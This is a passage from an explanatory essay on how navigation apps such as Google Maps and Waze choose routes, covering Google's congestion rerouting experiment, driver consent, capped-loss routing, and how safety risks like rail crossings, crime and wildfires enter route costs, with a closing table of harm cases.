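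Rerouting added one minute to the trips of the 50 rerouted drivers but shortened the average trip by 1.8 minutes. Comparing their 46-minute trips with the 42-minute trips of the 700 drivers still on the street would wrongly suggest that rerouting adds four minutes to a trip, since the street drivers were faster only because the others had left.

Google avoided this error by switching each city as a whole. The modified program handled every trip in the city on treatment days, and the ordinary program handled every trip on control days, with the two alternating over consecutive days. This is called a switchback design. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested the same design on computer networks, where data traffic also competes for limited capacity. It first measured the full effect of a change with a more elaborate experiment on two parallel links. Alternating between days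 with and without the change then gave an accurate estimate of that effect. Nearly any assignment of days worked, provided that each condition had at least one day.

However, alternating days cannot capture drivers' slower reactions. If a road improves permanently, some people who used to avoid it will start driving there, and the congestion may return, which planners call induced demand. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley researcher who worked on the study, told SFGate that "if you are too successful, then more people will start driving", according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). He said the team had kept its changes small for this reason. But drivers who found the freeway a little clearer on a Tuesday had no reason to expect the same on Wednesday, so even larger changes could hardly have caused induced demand. The results describe a new policy's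 effect in its first days better than its effect after a year.

### Faster roads

Averaged across the cities, the median increase in speed on the targeted segments was about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times of day. SFGate reported that the largest gain, about 4.6%, came in places such as Los Angeles where the team had targeted highways. It also reported that travel times fell by 0.7%.

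For a half-hour trip, 0.7% is about 13 seconds. No driver would notice this, and it would be hard to detect in a single city, where weather and accidents change traffic far more from day to day. The team therefore used a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates the effect for all cities and hours together. If the data for one city at one hour are noisy, the model moves the estimate for that city and hour toward the results for the others. Arora and Kreidieh report that the improvements were statistically significant.

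Changing so few trips had a measurable effect because the changes were concentrated on about 100 segments per city, and delay on a crowded road falls much faster than the number of cars. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, removing 5% of the cars cuts the delay by about 19%, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who had no part in the study, told SFGate that moving a few vehicles away from a bottleneck gives a "not gigantic but noticeable result".

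Data from New York support this explanation. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) studied the $9 toll that the city introduced in January 2025 for cars entering its central business district. Speeds rose by 11% in the toll area and also rose outside it, especially on roads that drivers often take to reach it. The researchers attribute the size of these gains to the same steep relationship between traffic and speed. Several of them also worked on the ten-city experiment, and both studies use Google Maps data, so the New York study is not fully independent confirmation.

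The environmental benefit was small. SFGate put it at about 1,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly the emissions of 200 cars. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, gives a similar figure for each city, while Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons per city per year. Even 5,000 tons would equal the emissions of only about 1,000 cars in a city that may have millions.

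### The drivers and roads that took the burden

Google's published summary does not report how much time rerouted drivers lost. Higher road speeds do not show whether these drivers lost time, because a longer route can take more time even at a higher speed. For example, driving 10 miles at 30 miles per hour takes 20 minutes, but driving 11 miles at 31 miles per hour takes more than 21.

A rough calculation suggests that drivers still saved time overall. Suppose 1,000 half-hour trips use the affected roads and the app reroutes 20 of them. A speed increase of 0.35% saves each of the other 980 drivers about 6 seconds, or 98 minutes in total. The 20 rerouted drivers would have to lose almost five minutes each to cancel this out. Losses that large are unlikely if the alternatives took about as long as the original routes.

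The rule about similar road types should have kept most freeway traffic from ending up on small residential streets, as it did in Leonia. In Atlanta, the program moved cars from the central highway to a larger number of segments, mostly around the edge of the region, and traffic on each rose by a fairly small amount. Arora and Kreidieh report that the peripheral roads maintained higher average speeds even with more vehicles. But the experiment also covered city streets, and the natural substitute for a crowded city street is another city street, which may also have homes along it.

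Arora and Kreidieh report speeds, fuel use and emissions, but they do not report crashes or residents' exposure to noise and pollution. A road can carry more cars at a good speed and still become more dangerous to cross. Any detour that lengthened a trip also added miles on which a crash could happen.

As on Leonia's streets, crash records alone might not reveal a small effect. Even if the affected roads in all ten cities had 10,000 crashes in six months, chance would often produce a 2% difference between treatment and control days. Hard braking is much more common than crashing, and Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* describes it as strongly correlated with crashes. Google could compare hard braking on treatment and control days, both on roads that lost traffic and on roads that gained it.

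### Did drivers agree to this?

Smith (2026) stated the main objection in the headline *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. According to Slashdot, Google declined to comment when SFGate asked whether it had told the rerouted drivers or the city authorities about the study.

Defenders of the experiment can reply that the alternatives took about as long as the usual routes. Roepel adds that users could still choose any route the app displayed. This is a good answer to the charge that the experiment harmed drivers, but a weaker one on consent, because people who believe that the app puts their fastest route first have little reason to study the others. Residents and drivers without the app had no such choice, and some of them got more traffic on their roads.

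Academic researchers usually get people's consent before experimenting on them. *Unravelling travellers' route choice behaviour at full-scale urban network* used six experiments from 2018 and 2019 in which people chose routes on a computer, so their choices did not affect their actual commutes. All participants signed a consent form that explained the purpose of the study, and they could leave at any time. In the United States, federal rules on research with human subjects mainly cover studies that the government funds or conducts, so a company can usually test changes to its own product without getting this kind of consent.

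Google could probably have run the experiment with volunteers. The switchback design compares all traffic on different days, so it does not require every driver to take part. Rerouting fewer cars would have made the effect smaller, and the team might have needed more cities or more time to detect it. Google could have given drivers a choice by telling them that routing would differ on some days, without naming the days so that they would not know when to expect lighter traffic.

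Drivers might also accept a slower route for money. In *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives*, Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky (2022) propose an algorithm that calculates which drivers should change routes to reduce total travel time, then offers each of them an incentive based on their preferences. The algorithm reduced congestion by up to 11% in their experiments. Drivers would take the slower route voluntarily, but someone would have to fund the incentives.

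Google Maps already makes one trade-off of this kind by default. Its fuel-efficient mode may list a slower route first if that route uses less fuel. Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* explains how to turn the mode off under "Prefer fuel-efficient routes" in the navigation settings. It warns that the mode could add 10 or 15 minutes to a trip, but gives no source for this. Google Research estimates that fuel-efficient routing has helped avoid 2.9 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions in the United States.

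Even without this mode, navigation can save fuel. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City, Google Maps users cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. But the total savings may be smaller when many people follow the same advice. The University of Minnesota warns that if a large share of drivers minimize their own emissions, congestion patterns will change, and cars emit more per mile in congested traffic.

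The fuel-efficient mode is easier to defend than the experiment because a leaf icon marks the recommended route and drivers can turn the mode off. Google could label routes that relieve congestion in the same way. Some drivers would surely refuse them because, unlike fuel-efficient routes, which save the driver gas, they mostly save other people time.

### Capping each driver's loss

Drivers are more likely to accept such routes if the app limits what they can lose. In 2005, Olaf Jahn, Rolf Möhring, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses proposed a method called constrained system-optimal routing. The program minimizes total travel time over all drivers, but it may assign a driver only to routes that meet a condition:

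length of the route ≤ (1 + ε) × length of the shortest route

If ε is 0.1, no driver gets a route more than 10% longer than the shortest. "Length" is a fixed number for each route, such as its distance or its travel time at user equilibrium. Fixing this number makes the calculation manageable, since actual travel times change whenever the program moves a driver. In tests on real road networks, the method produced less total travel time than user equilibrium and treated drivers more equally than the pure system optimum.

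A fixed length may not reflect large differences in actual travel time. In the two-road example, both roads take 45 minutes at user equilibrium, so a condition based on those times would allow either road. The program could then select the system optimum, in which half of the drivers take 50 minutes and the other half take 30.

A stricter version caps the minutes that a driver actually loses compared with user equilibrium. If the cap is c minutes, the highway may take at most 45 + c. With a share x of drivers on the street, the highway takes 60 − 20x minutes, so x must be at least 0.75 − c/20. The best result under each cap is:

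| Most a driver may lose | Share on the street | Minutes by street | Minutes by highway | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.75 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 minute | 0.70 | 42 | 46 | 43.2 |
| 2 minutes | 0.65 | 39 | 47 | 41.8 |
| 3 minutes | 0.60 | 36 | 48 | 40.8 |
| 5 minutes (system optimum) | 0.50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Permitting a loss of one minute shortens the average trip by 1.8 minutes, while the last two minutes of permitted loss together shorten it by only 0.8. Capping the loss at 3 minutes keeps 84% of the possible saving.

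A driver on the highway may still feel cheated under this cap, because the trip takes 48 minutes while the street takes 36. A 3-minute cap achieves much less if it instead limits how much slower a route may be than the fastest one at that moment. At least 71% of drivers must then stay on the street, and the average travel time falls only to 43.6 minutes. Google's preference for alternatives with similar travel times resembles this second kind of cap. That preference protected drivers well, and it probably helps explain why the gains were small.

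Another approach gives partial weight to the delay that a driver causes others. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used billions of mobile phone records to model the morning rush hour in five cities, with a central program that gave varying weight to the social good. A moderate weight was enough for a significant collective saving. The same is true in the two-road example. If the program counts half of the delay a driver causes others as part of each road's travel time, 58% of drivers take the street and the average trip lasts 40.6 minutes, which achieves 89% of the possible saving.

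Coordinating routes may help less in a real city where many drivers already use apps. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of traffic during the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. In the model, drivers took up to 7% longer when they kept to their usual routes than when each was given the fastest route or when routes were chosen to benefit all drivers. The advantage of choosing routes to benefit all drivers over giving each driver the fastest route was unclear.

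### When everyone gets the same advice

The system optimum improves on user equilibrium, but real-time recommendations can make traffic worse than user equilibrium because live data describe the road before the app's users react to them. According to *Urban traffic dynamic rerouting framework* (2021), systems that give the same guidance to vehicles with similar destinations tend to move congestion elsewhere without relieving it.

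Android Central's *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* describes one driver's experience of being rerouted. After an accident on Interstate 680 in California, Google Maps reported a 15-minute slowdown and suggested an exit that would save time. The exit led to a two-lane street, where a long line of cars was trying to enter a single turning lane. The drive took two and a half hours. The writer could not know how many of the other drivers were using Google Maps, but a street that could save time for 100 cars may well not do so for thousands.

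In the worst case, all traffic in the example would alternate between the two roads. Suppose all 1,000 drivers follow an app that recommends whichever road was faster in the previous round. If the street was slightly faster, everyone takes it and the trip takes 60 minutes. The highway is then empty, with a travel time of 40 minutes, so the app sends everyone there in the next round, and the trip again takes 60 minutes. Every trip is 15 minutes longer than at user equilibrium.

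The problem remains if only 200 drivers use the app, while 600 others always take the street and 200 always take the highway:

| Round | App sends its users to | Minutes by street | Minutes by highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Street | 48 | 44 |
| 2 | Highway | 36 | 48 |
| 3 | Street | 48 | 44 |

The app's users always end up on the slower road and take 48 minutes. Real traffic is less extreme because people leave at different times and apps also use forecasts. Still, Bittihn and Schadschneider's simulations showed milder fluctuations of this kind in heavy traffic.

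An app can prevent these swings by dividing its users among several routes. In the first case, it could send a random 75% of drivers to the street and the rest to the highway, and all would arrive in 45 minutes. *Urban traffic dynamic rerouting framework* cites an earlier algorithm that calculates several good routes for each trip and balances vehicles among them. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports that in a simulation of New York, a coordinating program called CityNav greatly reduced congestion in the busiest areas compared with Dijkstra's method. The simulation does not show how much better CityNav would be than a current commercial app.

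Google's experiment had little risk of such swings. The team chose the penalized segments in advance from historical data, so the penalties did not shift between roads as live readings changed.

### How selfish routing undoes a coordinated plan

A coordinated plan also has to work when some drivers do not follow it. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example use an app that sends them all to the highway to reduce the average travel time. The other 600 use apps that give each driver the fastest route, and all take the street. The average trip lasts 40.8 minutes, which is close to the system optimum, but the cooperative app's users take 48 minutes while everyone else takes 36.

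If 150 of the 400 get tired of this and switch to a competitor, 750 drivers take the street. Both roads then take 45 minutes again, and the plan's benefit is gone, although 250 people are still following it. In this example, an app with a quarter of the drivers or fewer can't reduce travel times, because selfish drivers fill all the space it frees on the street.

Navigation apps recalculate during the trip and offer a faster route when they find one. Unless the penalty also applies to these updates, an app may send a driver to the highway at the start of the trip and back to the street a few minutes later.

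Bayen proposed in 2018 that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes, which would require the companies to cooperate. Route Fifty doubted in *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) that such fierce competitors would like the idea. A company that cooperated alone would offer its users longer trips than its rivals. Google could run its experiment without losing many customers because the delays were small and few people knew about them, but a permanent policy would be harder to keep quiet.

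A city can avoid this problem with a toll, which applies to drivers whatever app they use. In New York, Cook and colleagues found that trips outside the toll area account for most of the total benefit to drivers. These trips vastly outnumber the tolled ones, so even a small gain on each adds up. Drivers also know about the toll before they set out, unlike the people Google rerouted. But $9 is a much heavier burden for some drivers than for others, while a delay of a minute or two takes about the same amount of time from everyone.

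## Adding safety to the route cost

In its ten-city experiment, Google relieved congestion by adding a penalty to about 100 road segments per city. A company could use the same method to improve safety, by adding penalty minutes to segments where people are more likely to get hurt. It would have to decide how many minutes to add for a given danger, and which dangers are too serious for any time saving to justify.

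A safety feature can also warn the driver without changing the route cost. American officials asked for such warnings about railroad crossings after a crash in 2015.

### The Oxnard collision

Before dawn on February 24, 2015, a truck driver heading south in Oxnard, California, meant to turn right onto East Fifth Street. A railroad track runs parallel to that street, 57 feet before it. The driver turned onto the track by mistake, and the truck got stuck after about 80 feet. He tried to push it off and then fled. A commuter train carrying 54 people hit the truck about 12 minutes after it got stuck. All four passenger cars derailed, and three rolled over. The engineer died a week later, and 32 other people on the train were injured.

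The driver was using Google Maps, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Train and Truck Crash on Railroad Right-of-Way and Subsequent Fire* (2016). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but cannot impose them. The driver had intended to take the correct street, so a different route cost would not obviously have helped. But the app had no data on railroad crossings and did not show that a track came just before the turn. At 15 miles per hour, a vehicle covers 57 feet in 2.6 seconds, so a driver who responds slightly too early to an instruction to turn right can end up on the track. The crossing's lights and gates were not active because no train was approaching yet.

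The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area. He had reported for work in Arizona almost 24 hours earlier, and a breakdown and a minor crash had greatly lengthened a six-hour trip. The agency did not list the app as a cause, but it concluded that he would have been less likely to make the wrong turn if the app had included the crossing.

That conclusion is plausible, though the road layout was also at fault. In 2010 another driver had made the same wrong turn at this crossing, and a train hit her car at low speed. By August 2015, the city and the railroad had extended the white line at the edge of the road up to the track and put up reflective posts beside it. These changes also help drivers who don't use an app.

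### Which companies added the crossings

In December 2016 the NTSB wrote to 14 companies and organizations, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, asking them to add railroad crossing data to their navigation apps and to reply within 90 days (*Safety Recommendation*, 2016). Google had already agreed in 2015 to use the locations of 250,000 crossings from the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety. Apple, Garmin, HERE and TomTom had agreed by April 2016, but several companies could not say when they would add the data because other projects had priority.

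By August 2019, only Garmin and TomTom had complied with the NTSB's request, according to Engadget's *Navigation apps still lack railroad safety info the NTSB requested* (2019). A month later, two congressmen wrote to the other 12 recipients. In their letter, in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio, Lipinski Request Update from 12 Companies on Grade Crossing Data* (2019), they said that 11 of the 14 had never answered the NTSB and that at least 541 people had died at crossings since the request. Alerts could have prevented only some of these deaths, because many drivers know the crossing is there but get caught on it in traffic or try to beat the train.

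Google told the NTSB in 2017 that it faced a "balancing act" between adding features and "overcrowding" the map, TechSpot reported. This concern has some merit, since drivers who hear a warning at the same quiet crossing every day may stop listening to warnings. However, the congressmen pointed out that navigation products already showed police locations and fast food restaurants.

Waze introduced crossing alerts with the Long Island Rail Road in 2018 and extended them nationwide in April 2020. It is less clear whether Google Maps did the same. *Evaluating Crowdsourced Data from Waze for Rail Safety* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2022) reported that Google Maps had recently added a similar feature. But NTSB chair Homendy told Congress in *Oral Testimony on Transportation and Infrastructure* (2024) that Google, Apple and Microsoft had yet to implement the recommendation.

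The type of alert may explain part of the disagreement. 9to5Google's *Google Maps starts showing railroad crossing alerts during navigation* describes a banner, which Google was introducing gradually, that appears near crossings with the words "Expect Delays". The banner presents a crossing as a possible delay. It would have helped somewhat in Oxnard by showing that there was a track, but a tired driver would have needed to know that the turn came after the track.

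The recommendation was still open for 10 of the 14 recipients as of January 2024, according to NTSB's *Testimony before the Railroads, Pipelines, and Hazardous Materials Subcommittee*. OpenStreetMap US, which supports the public map's volunteers in the United States, was not among the ten. In a letter to the group, Homendy (2023) accepted its work because volunteers had been systematically updating crossings since 2017. Drivers may still get no warning. Cawley (2019), the group's executive director, explained that the group could not legally require apps to highlight the crossings on its map, though at least one, OsmAnd, did announce them.

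There is little evidence that the alerts work. In a statement published by its parent agency, the MTA, the president of the Long Island Rail Road said they had "played a big role" in the railroad's improving safety record. But a better record after 2018 could also have come from changes to the crossings themselves, and in 2022 the Federal Railroad Administration noted that nobody had yet studied whether the alerts made crossings safer. Drivers still follow their GPS onto the tracks. Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) reports a June 2026 case that shut down a whole line. Abbott (2026), in *Don't be a statistic*, cites a federal count of 94 deaths in collisions between vehicles and trains in 2026 as of mid-July.

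### Three minutes against one in a million

To include danger in the route cost, a company has to express it in the same unit as time. It might, for example, have to compare route A with route B, which takes three minutes longer but lowers the risk of death by one in a million. American agencies make this kind of comparison when they evaluate roads and safety rules, because safety rules sometimes slow travel, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* points out.

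They price the risk with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in danger. If a million people would each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation puts the current value at $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars. Caltrans (2026) lists federal values for travel time of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for trips between cities.

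| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | None | 3 minutes, or $1.09 |
| Extra risk of death | 1 in a million, or $14.20 | None |
| Extra cost | $14.20 | $1.09 |

Route B costs $13.11 less per person than route A. The extra risk on route A is equivalent to 39 minutes of local travel, or 30 minutes on a trip between cities. Route B would cost less at any value placed on a life above $1.09 million, so the result does not depend on the exact figure. Three minutes of local travel are worth a reduction in risk of about one in 13 million.

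However, a one-in-a-million difference in the risk of death is large for an ordinary trip. Google Research cites 38,585 traffic deaths in the United States in 2023. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to about 83 miles of average driving. On a ten-mile trip, halving the average risk would be worth $0.85, or 2.3 minutes of travel time. If the safer route took three minutes longer, the faster route would still have the lower total cost when counting only deaths. Including injuries and vehicle damage would increase the value of the safer route.

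The same method shows why a warning suits railroad crossings better than a penalty. According to the NTSB, 272 people died in collisions at crossings in 2022. With 250,000 crossings, the average crossing has one death about every 900 years. If 1,000 people a day use it, the risk each time is about 1 in 335 million, which is worth 4 cents or 7 seconds. A 7-second penalty would almost never change a route, and in Oxnard the driver had to cross the track anyway. A warning takes even less time and might have kept him off it.

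### The fastest route and the safest

In the best-known comparison of fast and safe routes, Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord of Texas A&M University studied trips between five metropolitan areas in Texas, using data on roads, traffic, weather and past crashes. They reported in 2022 that taking a route that took 8% less time could raise the risk of a crash by 23%.

Whether the faster route is worth the added risk depends on the length of the trip. Suppose the safer route takes two hours and covers 100 miles, with the average risk of death for that distance, 1.2 in a million. A route that is 8% faster saves 9.6 minutes, worth $4.51 at the value of time for trips between cities. If the risk of death rises by 23%, as much as the risk of a crash, the added danger costs $3.92. The faster route is then better by 59 cents, but adding a dollar for injuries and repairs would make the safer route better.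 A navigation app that counts only minutes would choose the faster route in both cases.

The risk of each road segment is hard to estimate because crashes are rare. If a stretch of road has an injury crash every ten years on average, there is a 61% chance that five years of records contain none. A program that estimated risk from those records alone would rate most such stretches as perfectly safe and the rest as very dangerous.

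Hard braking offers far more data, and Google Research suggests using it to find high-risk locations and predict collisions. In 2026, Google researchers compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto, the company's software for car dashboards, with crashes reported to the police in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking also had more crashes.

This makes hard braking a useful proxy for crashes, but not necessarily for deaths. Drivers brake hard at busy merges and traffic lights, where many collisions only dent the cars. On a fast rural road, a drowsy driver can drift into oncoming traffic without braking. A route cost based on hard braking alone could therefore send drivers from a road with many minor crashes to one with fewer but deadlier crashes. Designers could reduce this problem by combining braking data with speed limits, road types and records of serious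 injuries.

They would also have to decide whose risk to count. A city street with a 25-mile-per-hour limit may be very safe for someone inside a car but less safe for children crossing it. If the program counts only the driver's risk, adding safety to the route cost could increase cut-through traffic on such streets.

Google has already used braking data in routing. In May 2021 it announced that Maps would compare the fastest routes and recommend the one with the least expected hard braking if the arrival time was the same or only slightly later. The company estimated that this could eliminate 100 million hard-braking events a year. Using safety as a tiebreaker is easy to defend because no driver loses much time, but the rule might reject a route like B if Google considers three minutes more than a slight delay. Including risk in the route cost would accept route B, but on some trips it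 would also accept delays that drivers find annoying.

### Crime in Brazil and Cape Town

Navigation companies have also faced demands to keep drivers away from violent crime. In October 2015, Francisco and Regina Múrmura were using Waze to get to Quintino Bocaiúva Avenue, near the beach in Niterói, across the bay from Rio de Janeiro. The app instead directed them to a street with the same name in Caramujo, a poor neighborhood. Gunmen there fired at their car, and Regina Múrmura, who was 70, died.

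A penalty on dangerous streets would not have saved her, because the app had the wrong destination and every route to it ended in Caramujo. The penalty would have added the same number of minutes to each route and left their ranking unchanged. Waze said at the time that it was difficult to keep drivers out of a dangerous neighborhood if they had chosen it as their destination, and that residents had to be able to get home. Before the 2016 Olympics, the company introduced warnings in Rio for drivers heading into high-crime areas. A warning works well here because residents can dismiss it and a visitor expecting a beach would notice that something was wrong.

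In November 2023, an American visitor, Walter Fischel, was driving from Cape Town's airport toward Simon's Town when his navigation app led him through Nyanga, a township next to the airport with one of the highest murder counts in South Africa. Attackers there shot him in the face and robbed him, but he survived. Three months earlier, a British surgeon, Kar Hao Teoh, was shot dead in Nyanga after turning off the main road from the airport, though it is uncertain whether an app was involved. South Africa's tourism minister, Patricia de Lille, raised the matter with Google and said the company had stopped recommending the route through Nyanga.

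Removing one shortcut near an airport is fairly easy to justify, because visitors can stay on the highway and lose little time. Excluding whole districts is harder to justify. In 2012 Microsoft received a patent on pedestrian directions that could route people around neighborhoods with high rates of violent crime. Journalists called it the "avoid ghetto" feature, and critics objected that it would mark poor and often Black neighborhoods as places to avoid.

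The objection is also practical. Shops and restaurants lose customers when an app keeps drivers out of a district, and people who never see the place have no chance to revise their opinion of it. The diverted drivers also add traffic to other streets. The avoided district may get some benefit from having less through traffic, which Leonia went to court to achieve. But Leonia asked for the restriction and kept its streets open to visitors, while the residents of a supposedly dangerous district may not know that an app is routing drivers around it.

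Crime statistics can also give a routing program the wrong estimate of the risk to someone driving through. Suppose a busy road has 100 robberies of drivers a year among a million trips, and a quiet one has 5 among 10,000. A crime map would show 20 times as many robberies on the busy road, but the risk per trip is higher on the quiet one (1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 10,000). Murder counts are an even weaker guide, because most victims in a place like Nyanga live there.

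A fairer rule would be based on the rate of attacks on drivers per trip, apply to particular roads at particular hours, and expire unless new evidence supported it. It would need more data than most cities have, since even a dangerous road may have only a few attacks a year. Until the data exist, a company can reasonably act on a well-documented pattern of attacks on one road, as Google did near the airport, and rely on warnings elsewhere.

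### When a penalty is too small

If a road through a wildfire takes 10 minutes and has a penalty of 60, its route cost is 70 minutes. The program then makes these choices:

| Time by the safe detour | Cost of the burning road | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 70 minutes | Detour |
| 69 minutes | 70 minutes | Detour |
| 90 minutes | 70 minutes | Burning road |

With a 60-minute penalty, the app still chooses the road through the fire if the detour takes more than 60 minutes longer. A larger penalty only raises this limit. Even a seven-hour penalty would be too small for a detour like the one in 2022, when navigation apps wrongly sent people around Wyoming and added eight hours to their trips.

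At the official values, a fire that would kill one driver in 1,000 warrants a penalty of $14,200 per person, which equals 651 hours of local travel, or 27 days, longer than any real detour. A penalty that reflected the true danger would keep drivers off the burning road as long as any other road was open. Penalties fail in practice because designers choose them for nuisances such as gravel, or because the program has no good estimate of the danger. If the program treated the fire as a one-in-a-million risk, the penalty would be only 39 minutes.

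Even with a penalty of 27 days, the program will return the burning road if it is the only one left. It will report that it found no route only if a hard constraint excludes that road. Another reason not to rely on the calculation for dangers this large is that the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. Someone who would accept $14.20 for a one-in-a-million risk of death would be unlikely to accept $14.2 million for certain death.

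### What a false closure costs

The official values can also be used to estimate the cost of a hard constraint that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a false report closes a highway and sends 2,000 people, each in their own car, on a detour that is 45 minutes and 30 miles longer. They lose 1,500 hours, worth $32,700. They also drive 60,000 extra miles, which at the average risk adds 0.00072 expected deaths, valued at $10,224. The total is about $42,900, or $21.46 per person.

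How certain a company should be before it closes a road depends on the reason for closing it. If a report describes a fire that would kill one driver in 1,000, ignoring a true report costs $14,200 per person in expected harm, while closing the road costs $21.46. The road is therefore worth closing if the report has at least a 1 in 660 chance of being true.

If the report describes road works, a driver who ignores it and finds the road closed only has to turn around and take the detour. Suppose turning around takes 5 minutes and the detour adds 45. Closing the road on the map adds 45 minutes to every driver's trip. Leaving it open adds 50 minutes if the report is true and nothing if it is false. In terms of time alone, closing the road is worthwhile only if the report is at least 90% likely to be true.

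An app should wait for confirmation before acting on a report of road works on a trunk road, such as Scotland's A9, which a false closure emptied of app users. It should act at once on an unconfirmed report of a missing bridge or a fire, then check it quickly. A map that marks both kinds of road only as closed doesn't record this difference.

This rule fails during an evacuation, when a false closure can be as deadly as a missing one. If a false closure blocks the fastest way out and the next road raises an evacuee's risk of death by one in 1,000, it also does $14,200 of expected harm per person. There is then no good reason to prefer either error, and the only remedy is better information. Some of it may come directly from road authorities. In India, Google has announced a partnership in which the national highway authority shares nearly real-time data on closures and repairs. Google still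 tells users to remain alert because conditions change quickly.

### Learning route costs from drivers

Designers can learn route costs from the routes that drivers chose in the past instead of choosing every penalty themselves. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues at Google, describes one way to do this. In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns which actions earn the highest rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and works out which rewards would explain them. For a routing program, a high reward means a low route cost.

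The program starts with a guess at each segment's cost and predicts which routes drivers would take. It compares the prediction with the routes they actually took, then lowers the cost of segments they used more than predicted and raises the cost of those they used less. It repeats this until the predicted and actual routes roughly match.

For example, suppose drivers can take a dirt track in 10 minutes or a paved road in 13, and 80% take the slower, paved road. A common version of the method assumes that a route's popularity falls exponentially with its cost, so the difference in cost between two routes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their users. Here the ratio is 80 to 20, and its logarithm is about 1.4. If one unit of cost equals one minute, the track must cost 1.4 minutes more than the paved road, or 14.4 in total. The track takes 10 minutes to drive, so the penalty for its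 surface is 4.4 minutes. The method infers this penalty from the routes drivers take, without designers or drivers having to specify it.

Doing this for the whole world is hard because the road network has hundreds of millions of segments. Considering every route a driver might take gives robust results but requires an enormous amount of computation, while considering only the best route requires much less but is less reliable. Barnes and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method that considers many possibilities for the first part of a trip and uses a faster search for the rest. The designers can choose where to switch. They also compressed the road graph and divided the world into regions that computers could process at the same time.

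The learned costs improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Google measured quality by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one people drove, as it explained in a 2023 blog post. If half of the routes had matched before, 58 to 62% would match afterward. This is good evidence that the program learned what drivers prefer, but it doesn't show that the routes became safer, because recommending a dangerous road counts as a success if many people use it.

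An example from Google shows the method's strength and its limits. Google Maps treated a road in Nottingham, England, as private because it had a large gate, and sent drivers on a longer detour. Drivers regularly used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed. The program learned this and began to recommend the road. This is an improvement on nearly every day, but the program can't tell from drivers' past choices when the gate will be shut.

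Rare hazards have almost no effect on learned costs. Suppose 60% of drivers normally choose a canyon road over an alternative, and a fire threatens the road on one day in five years. Even if every driver avoids it that day, its share over the five years falls only from 60% to 59.97%. By the formula above, the program would raise the road's cost by 0.0014 minutes, less than a tenth of a second. The penalty should be very large on the day of the fire and zero on the other 1,825 or so days, but the program learns one tiny penalty that applies every day.

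Labeling the days that had fires would help, because the program could then learn a separate cost for roads near a fire. It would still have few examples, and some would be misleading. A driver who followed an app toward the Skirball fire would appear in the data as someone who preferred that street. Drivers who avoided the street may have seen smoke or heard a police officer, but the program would have to infer their reason from the map.

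Smaller risks are even harder to detect from trip records. A driver who takes a road with a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip almost always arrives, and the record looks the same as one from a safe road. Two trips a day for a year would add up to a risk of less than 1 in 1,000, too little for the driver to learn from experience which road is safer. Crash records and braking data from many drivers can reveal the difference, but a program that imitates drivers' choices will miss it because the drivers are unaware of it.

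## What the cases show about specifying an objective

Data from past trips includes very little about fires or missing bridges, so the designers of a routing program have to decide in advance how it should treat dangers like these. In the documented cases, those decisions went wrong sometimes because the map company had the wrong facts about a road, and sometimes because the facts were right but the formula for ranking routes left out something that mattered.

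| Case | What the program minimized | Left out or unknown | Who was harmed | Who could have known | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonia, until 2018 | Driver's time | Burden on residents | Residents | App companies, from their own routes | A lasting limit on through traffic |
| Baxter Street, until 2018 | Driver's time | The slope and the crashes | Drivers and residents | Waze, from a resident's letter | A penalty, or the later one-way rule |
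| Oxnard, 2015 | Driver's time | The railroad crossing | People on the train | Google, from federal data | A warning before the turn |
| Bel-Air, 2017 | Driver's time | The evacuation zone | Drivers, who lost time | The city and Waze, from a public order | Closing the zone on the map |
| Sierra Nevada, 2021 | Driver's time | Snow on mountain roads | Drivers; road crews put at risk | Google, from the sheriff's warnings | A closure rule for winter storms |
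| Hickory, 2022 | Driver's time | The missing bridge | Philip Paxson and his family | Google, from a resident's reports; the owners | Checking the report, or a barricade |
| Gothuruth, 2023 | Driver's time | Possibly nothing, since the river was on the map | Two doctors | Whoever maintained the road | A barricade, or an alert at the dead end |
| Mojave, 2023 | Driver's time | The state of the track | Drivers | Google, from cars turning back | Excluding tracks with no recent complete trip |
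| Bareilly, 2024 | Driver's time | The broken bridge | Three men | The Public Works Department | A barricade and a closure notice |
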